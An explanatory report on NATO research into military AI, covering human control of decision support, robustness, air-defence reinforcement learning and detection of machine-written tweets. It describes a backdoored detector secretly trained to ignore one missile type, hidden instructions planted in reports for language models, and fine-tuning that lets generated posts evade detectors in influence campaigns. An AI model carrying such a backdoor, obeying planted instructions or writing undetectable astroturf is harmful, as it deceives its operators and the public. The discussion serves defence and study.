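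Workshop participants were concerned that adversaries could divide a community by spreading false news through bots, automated social media accounts that pass for real people. They concluded that NATO should consider a "proactive stance". This could mean anything from warning the public about a false story before it spreads to running influence campaigns, which an alliance of democracies would find much harder to justify. Bots in 2019 mostly relayed messages that people had written, but language models can now also write the messages and converse with people who reply.

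### Keeping people in control

Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, wrote the Budapest paper on how people can stay in control of systems that use AI. The idea of meaningful human control came from the debate on autonomous weapons, but the problem of keeping control extends beyond weapons. Boardman and Butcher treat meaningful human control as one of two main aspects of human involvement, the one that concerns ethical and legal obligations. Armed forces also have practical reasons to want control, because a system can comply with the law and still be unsafe or fail to do what the commander intended.

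Leaving the final choice to a person, as decision support does, doesn't solve this. An officer who has to approve or reject 60 recommended targets in an hour has full authority to refuse any of them but only a minute for each. With nothing to check the recommendations against, the officer will probably approve most of them, which is hard to call informed control. More time, independent information and training in how the system tends to fail would all help, but they would also reduce the speed that made the system attractive.

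Other researchers, inside and outside the STO, have since cited Boardman and Butcher's paper. Research on human control has also grown. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the STO's January 2026 report on the subject describes a broad consensus that future battlefields will require human control, and presents a model of how different methods of control interact. That consensus leaves open how much time, information and authority a person needs in a particular case.

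### What can be traced to the roadmap

The IST-173 team gave the Board options for maintaining the roadmap after the team's work ended. Public documents do not make clear which option the Board chose, or whether anyone kept updating the roadmap. The Board's answer may be in restricted documents, since most of the reports covered by the 2022 review require a login to the STO website. NATO STO listed the team's work under "Advice to leadership" in its 2020 *Highlights*.

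The roadmap team reported that the gaps it identified had led to a new research activity on AI and simulation, the roadmap's clearest result. The activity's title matches that of MSG-189, which NATO STO included in its 2021 *Highlights*. MSG-189 covered the use of AI in immersive simulation, both for training and for analysing courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff prepares for a commander. It belonged to the modelling and simulation group, so by the team's account the roadmap led to work outside the IST Panel.

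The NATO Chief Scientist's 2022 review also draws on the roadmap, in places almost word for word. Granak and colleagues present the lack of the tools that the team had asked for, such as automatic data cleaning and the detection of circular reporting, as a key finding about command and control. This is weak evidence that the gaps still existed in 2022, because the review was partly a summary of the roadmap.

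Some of the gaps were older than the roadmap. IST-106, a task group that ran from 2011 to 2014, had already examined how to align and combine conflicting information from many sources. SAS-111, which worked from 2015 to 2018, concluded that headquarters and other NATO bodies needed to share both raw and processed data. The gaps are more credible because different groups found them, but this also makes it harder to attribute later NATO documents' mentions of the same problems to the roadmap.

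A presentation by NATO (2024) on its data and AI policies listed scarce, poor-quality data and distrust of "black box" systems as obstacles. NATO Allied Command Transformation still holds that AI needs accessible and shareable data to be useful. Anyone who had tried to apply AI to military data could have reached these conclusions without reading the roadmap.

Ivana Ilic Mestric, of NATO's communications agency, took part in IST-173 and presented work in Budapest. She later gave an interview about the NATO AI Masterclass to NITECH, a NATO technology magazine. The course teaches NATO personnel about AI, which is close to what the roadmap team had recommended for decision makers. Mestric may have carried ideas from the roadmap to the course, but her connection to both doesn't prove that one led to the other.

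NATO's most visible adoption of AI decision support was its purchase of Maven Smart System NATO (MSS NATO) from the American company Palantir. NATO's communications agency acquired the software in March 2025 for use by the alliance's operational command in Europe. It uses machine learning and data analysis to combine intelligence, give commanders a clearer picture of the situation, support planning and speed up decisions, according to EurAsian Times' *NATO Acquires “NATO MSS”, An AI-Enabled Warfighting System*. At Bordeaux, Kerbusch and colleagues had proposed using AI for several of these tasks.

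The resemblance is weak evidence of influence. NATO bought a version of an existing product, and the Maven name goes back to a US Defense Department project that began in 2017, before the Bordeaux meeting. The communications agency had staff at Bordeaux and on the roadmap team. What they learned may have helped the agency decide what to ask for, but no public document shows that it did.

Buying the software does not close the gaps either. A system that combines intelligence from many countries must still detect when three reports come from one source, and a faster system can spread a repeated mistake to all its users sooner.

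## The 2021 symposium on AI for hybrid military operations

The IST Panel held its symposium online on 5 and 6 October 2021, with three keynotes and 34 papers in seven groups. Roy Streit, an American mathematician known for work on target tracking, wrote the technical evaluation report. By a rough count, the presenters it names included nine from the United States, eight from Germany and four from the United Kingdom.

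The count leaves out co-authors and the audience, so the prize-winning paper counts once despite having ten authors. One of them, Linus Luotsinen, had also co-written the Swedish review presented at Bordeaux. Researchers from Sweden, which had not yet joined NATO, and Switzerland, which is not a member, also contributed papers.

Streit found the evidence in some papers weak. Several teams used games or public posts, which are easier to share than records of real operations but are less reliable evidence about those operations.

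### Why hybrid operations are hard for machine learning

Hostile acts are rare, and many look like accidents. A ship that cuts an undersea cable may have done so deliberately or by accidentally dragging its anchor. Suppose a system checks 100,000 cable faults, network outages and similar incidents a year, of which ten are hostile. If it catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about ten real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. Ten cases are also too few to confirm the 99% detection rate, since a single miss would lower the measured rate to 90%.

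A single hybrid campaign might leave traces in ship tracks, network logs, bank transfers and posts in several languages, each of which would look harmless on its own. Different companies and ministries hold these records, so software has to match names, times and places across them before it can look for a pattern. Governments may never establish who was responsible for an incident, so nobody can label it correctly as training data.

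Opponents also change their methods. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, points out that the designers of these techniques did not have intelligent opponents in mind. If a government learns that loitering ships attract attention, it can use a ship that keeps moving, which a system trained on the previous campaign may miss.

It is just as hard to tell whether a response works. Maarten Vonk addressed this problem in a later ICMCIS paper, summarised by HCSS, a Dutch think tank. Vonk used a Bayesian network, a set of events linked by probabilities, to simulate how various measures would work against a cyber attack on critical infrastructure. When there are few past cases, experts can estimate the probabilities, but the results are then only as good as those estimates.

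### The prize-winning paper on robustness

*Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* (de Marchi, Sharp and colleagues, 2021), which came from an STO research task group, won the Best Paper Award. Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when data or conditions change or an adversary interferes. The abstract is written as a plan of work, so it explains the group's questions more clearly than its answers.

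The group thought that plenty of projects already studied how to manipulate machine learning, but too few studied how to build systems that withstand it. One of its examples is a missile detector secretly trained to ignore one type of missile. The model may be too large and complex for the buyer to find the fault by inspecting it. Testing may also miss the fault, because if the buyer tests the detector on 10,000 images of 50 missile types and the ignored missile is a 51st type, the sabotaged detector can score as well as a sound one.

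Even a carefully trained system can be deceived by false data once it is in use. An opponent who can predict what the sensors will record can prepare convincing fakes, so de Marchi and colleagues wanted the input to be hard to predict. A force could, for example, vary when and where its sensors collect data.

They also wanted armed forces to be able to show afterwards that a decision was correct given the information available at the time. This is difficult when a model keeps learning, because a model that changes every night may not reproduce on Friday the recommendation it gave on Monday. The operator would have to save the inputs, the output and the exact version of the model, and even then the record would not necessarily show why the system made its recommendation. With current AI agents there is more to save, because a recommendation may depend on dozens of searches and intermediate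 steps.

#### Putting a number on robustness

The simplest way to measure robustness is to attack a model and see how accurate it remains. This gives only an upper limit on its robustness, because a better attack may lower its accuracy further.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a method in 2019 that gives a guarantee. A program makes thousands of copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If that answer comes up with a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half, no alteration smaller than R can change the result:

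R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is 0.32. The attack described in connection with the Bordeaux meeting shifted 150,000 pixel values by 0.01 each. Its size is 0.01 × √150,000, or about 3.87, which is about twelve times the largest change the guarantee covers. If the attacker shifts every value equally, the guarantee covers shifts of only about 0.0008 per value, less than one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image.

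A guarantee can therefore be mathematically sound but too small to be very useful. Stronger noise makes the guarantee larger but the classifier less accurate. The guarantee also would not help with thick fog, which changes far more of the image, or with the detector that ignores one type of missile.

#### When allies combine their models

Robustness is harder to establish when several countries contribute parts of a system. Suppose three allies each supply a detector that misses 5% of hostile drones, and the combined system raises an alarm if any of them does. If the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss a given drone is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But if the detectors were trained on the same public images, they may all fail on the same drones, and the combined system could miss as many as one in 20.

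Separate national tests cannot show which figure is closer to the truth. The allies would have to run all three detectors on the same cases, which would show each country the weaknesses of the others' detectors. They would also have to repeat the test whenever a country updated its model.

If the models instead work in sequence, with one finding an object, the next identifying it and the last judging its intent, three models that are each right 95% of the time could all be right in as few as 85% of cases. Even that figure assumes that the second and third models do as well on the previous model's output as they did on their own test data, which is unlikely if that output contains mistakes their developers never saw.

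### Air defence and chess

Swiss researchers presented work on reinforcement learning for air defence. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually chooses high-scoring actions more often. According to armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office, the project used the commercial computer game *Command: Modern Operations*.

The difficulty was the number of possible strategies. If ten units each have five possible actions, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations for one step and about 95 trillion for two. In the first year, the researchers therefore tested Monte Carlo tree search, which needs less computing time because it concentrates on the more promising strategies.

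The method builds a tree of possible moves. It picks a branch, plays the game forward from there, and records the result for every move that led to it. To choose the next branch, a common version of the method gives each one a score:

w/n + c · √(ln N / n)

Here w is the number of wins from a branch, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the total number of trials, and c is a constant, often about 1.4. The first part favours moves that have worked, and the second favours moves the program has seldom tried.

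Suppose sending fighters has won six trials out of ten and waiting has won two out of five. Sending fighters scores 0.6 + 1.4 × √(2.71/10), or about 1.33. Waiting scores 0.4 + 1.4 × √(2.71/5), or about 1.43. The program will try waiting next, although it has the worse record, because five trials are too few to rule it out.

A strategy found this way may fail in practice if the game is inaccurate. For example, if the game gives a radar too long a range, the program will learn to rely on that range. The basic form of tree search also assumes complete information about the state of the game, but a real commander does not know where all the enemy's aircraft are.

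The same Swiss institutes have continued this research. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) divides decisions between policies that control individual aircraft and a "commander" policy that gives them broader orders. This reduces the number of combinations each policy must consider. The work still takes place in preset simulations, where failure is safe and inexpensive, but it remains unclear how well the tactics would transfer to real aircraft.

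At the symposium, researchers from Fraunhofer, a German group of applied research institutes, worked on explaining chess moves as a stand-in for military operations. Chess is a sensible starting point because its rules are exact and a strong chess program can check a claim such as "this move protects the queen". No comparable program can check a claim that moving a battalion will deter an attack. Chess also has no hidden pieces, civilians or disputes about what counts as winning, so a method that explains chess moves well may not explain an operational plan.

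### Uncertain reports

Researchers from TNO addressed uncertainty in intelligence reports. NATO staffs commonly grade the reliability of a source from A to F and the credibility of its information from 1 to 6. Analysts also express uncertainty with words such as "likely" and "possible". If software extracts "attack on the port" from a report but drops the word "likely", it presents an estimate as a fact.

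Keeping the word "likely" doesn't solve the problem, because people interpret it differently. One reader may take it to mean 60% and another 85%. If a plan depends on three independent events that are all "likely", the first reader should put the chance of all three at about 22% and the second at about 61%.

In 2021, finding such expressions reliably usually required a purpose-built model and labelled examples in each language. A general language model can now do it on request, and also translate the report, list its claims and compare them with earlier ones. But language models sometimes make the same mistake by dropping qualifications when they summarise. A report, web page or post may also contain hidden, hostile instructions meant for the model that reads it.

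### Digital ethics

Wolfgang Koch, of Fraunhofer's institute for communication and information processing, presented a paper on digital ethics. In his view, only people can have responsibility, so engineers have to design AI that helps people act responsibly, and armed forces have to develop their personnel's ethical judgement as well as their technical skill.

This moves part of the ethical question from combat to the design stage, when there is more time to think about it. Some of what Koch wants can become a technical requirement. For example, a buyer can specify that operators must be able to see which sensors support an identification and how certain it is, then test whether they find and understand this information under time pressure.

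But a system could pass such a test and still be used irresponsibly. A clearer display won't settle whether a commander should accept a 10% risk of striking the wrong vehicle, because that is not an engineering question. Koch's emphasis on training people as well as designing systems is therefore important to the argument, though it is harder to check.

### Machine-written tweets

FOI, the Swedish Defence Research Agency, contributed a paper on detecting machine-written tweets. Language models could already write convincing short posts in 2021, but ChatGPT was more than a year away and few people had used such a model.

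Most detectors work in one of two ways. Some are classifiers that developers train on human and machine text. Others measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since generated text tends to use more predictable words. If a model gives the four words of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, their geometric mean is about 0.45. A more surprising phrase, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.05, has a mean of about 0.11. The difference is useful over several pages, but a tweet has so few words that one unusual name can change the result.

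In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), of Canada's National Research Council, tested detectors of machine-written text against an opponent who makes some effort. They collected 11,000 human tweets on 11 divisive subjects, including Brexit, abortion and the war in Ukraine. They used only tweets from before March 2022, to reduce the chance that any were machine-written. They then used four language models from OpenAI and Meta to produce about 505,000 posts. In the most realistic version, they gave a model the topic and opinion of a human tweet and asked it to write a new tweet with the same topic and opinion.

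They used each model both as its developer supplied it and after fine-tuning (further training) on up to 2,000 real tweets. Fine-tuning cost between three cents and $26 per model.

Fine-tuning removed many of the signs that a text is machine-written. The researchers compared posts on a scale where 0 means no difference from human tweets and 1 means that every machine post has more of a feature than every human one. The standard GPT-4o model scored 0.92 for emojis and 0.60 for length. After fine-tuning, the scores fell to 0.05 and 0.08. The fine-tuned model still used noticeably fewer hashtags than people did.

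A detector trained on similar examples recognised posts from the standard models with up to 99% accuracy. It did much worse on posts from the fine-tuned models. Detectors without access to the fine-tuned model did particularly badly, which matters because someone running an influence campaign has no reason to publish the model. Access to a closely related model did not solve the problem. People did no better than the software. In a study with 250 participants, readers judged correctly only 54% of the time when the machine posts came from a fine-tuned model, barely better than guessing.

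The experiment used models from 2024, so the results may understate how well current ones can imitate people. It covered only English posts on one platform. The detectors saw each post on its own, whereas investigators can also check when accounts were created and whether they post at the same times or promote the same links. These signs are more useful against a coordinated campaign than against a single account.

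FOI returned to the subject in *AI-genererat innehåll och desinformation på sociala medier* (Voytiv and Svahn, 2026), a review for the Swedish media authority of research from June 2022 to June 2025. Voytiv and Svahn found that people consistently struggle to recognise synthetic content. Most of the research consisted of technical experiments, often on Twitter/X, so more than four years after the symposium, a high score in a laboratory test was still poor evidence that a detector would work on a live platform. The reviewers called for more work on how detectors perform in real conditions.

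Detecting machine text is also less useful than it once was. Many people now use AI to translate or polish their own posts, so a machine-written post may express a real person's opinion. Dawkins and colleagues were mainly concerned with astroturfing, in which a campaign fakes widespread support. Fact-checking each post won't expose it, because the posts may contain only opinions.

The volume of such posts may force defenders to use AI as well. In the STO paper *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare*, van Diggelen, Rowa and colleagues (2025) warn that AI-assisted information operations could overwhelm human defenders. But if an automated system wrongly flags 1% of a million genuine accounts, it will mislabel 10,000 real people as bots.
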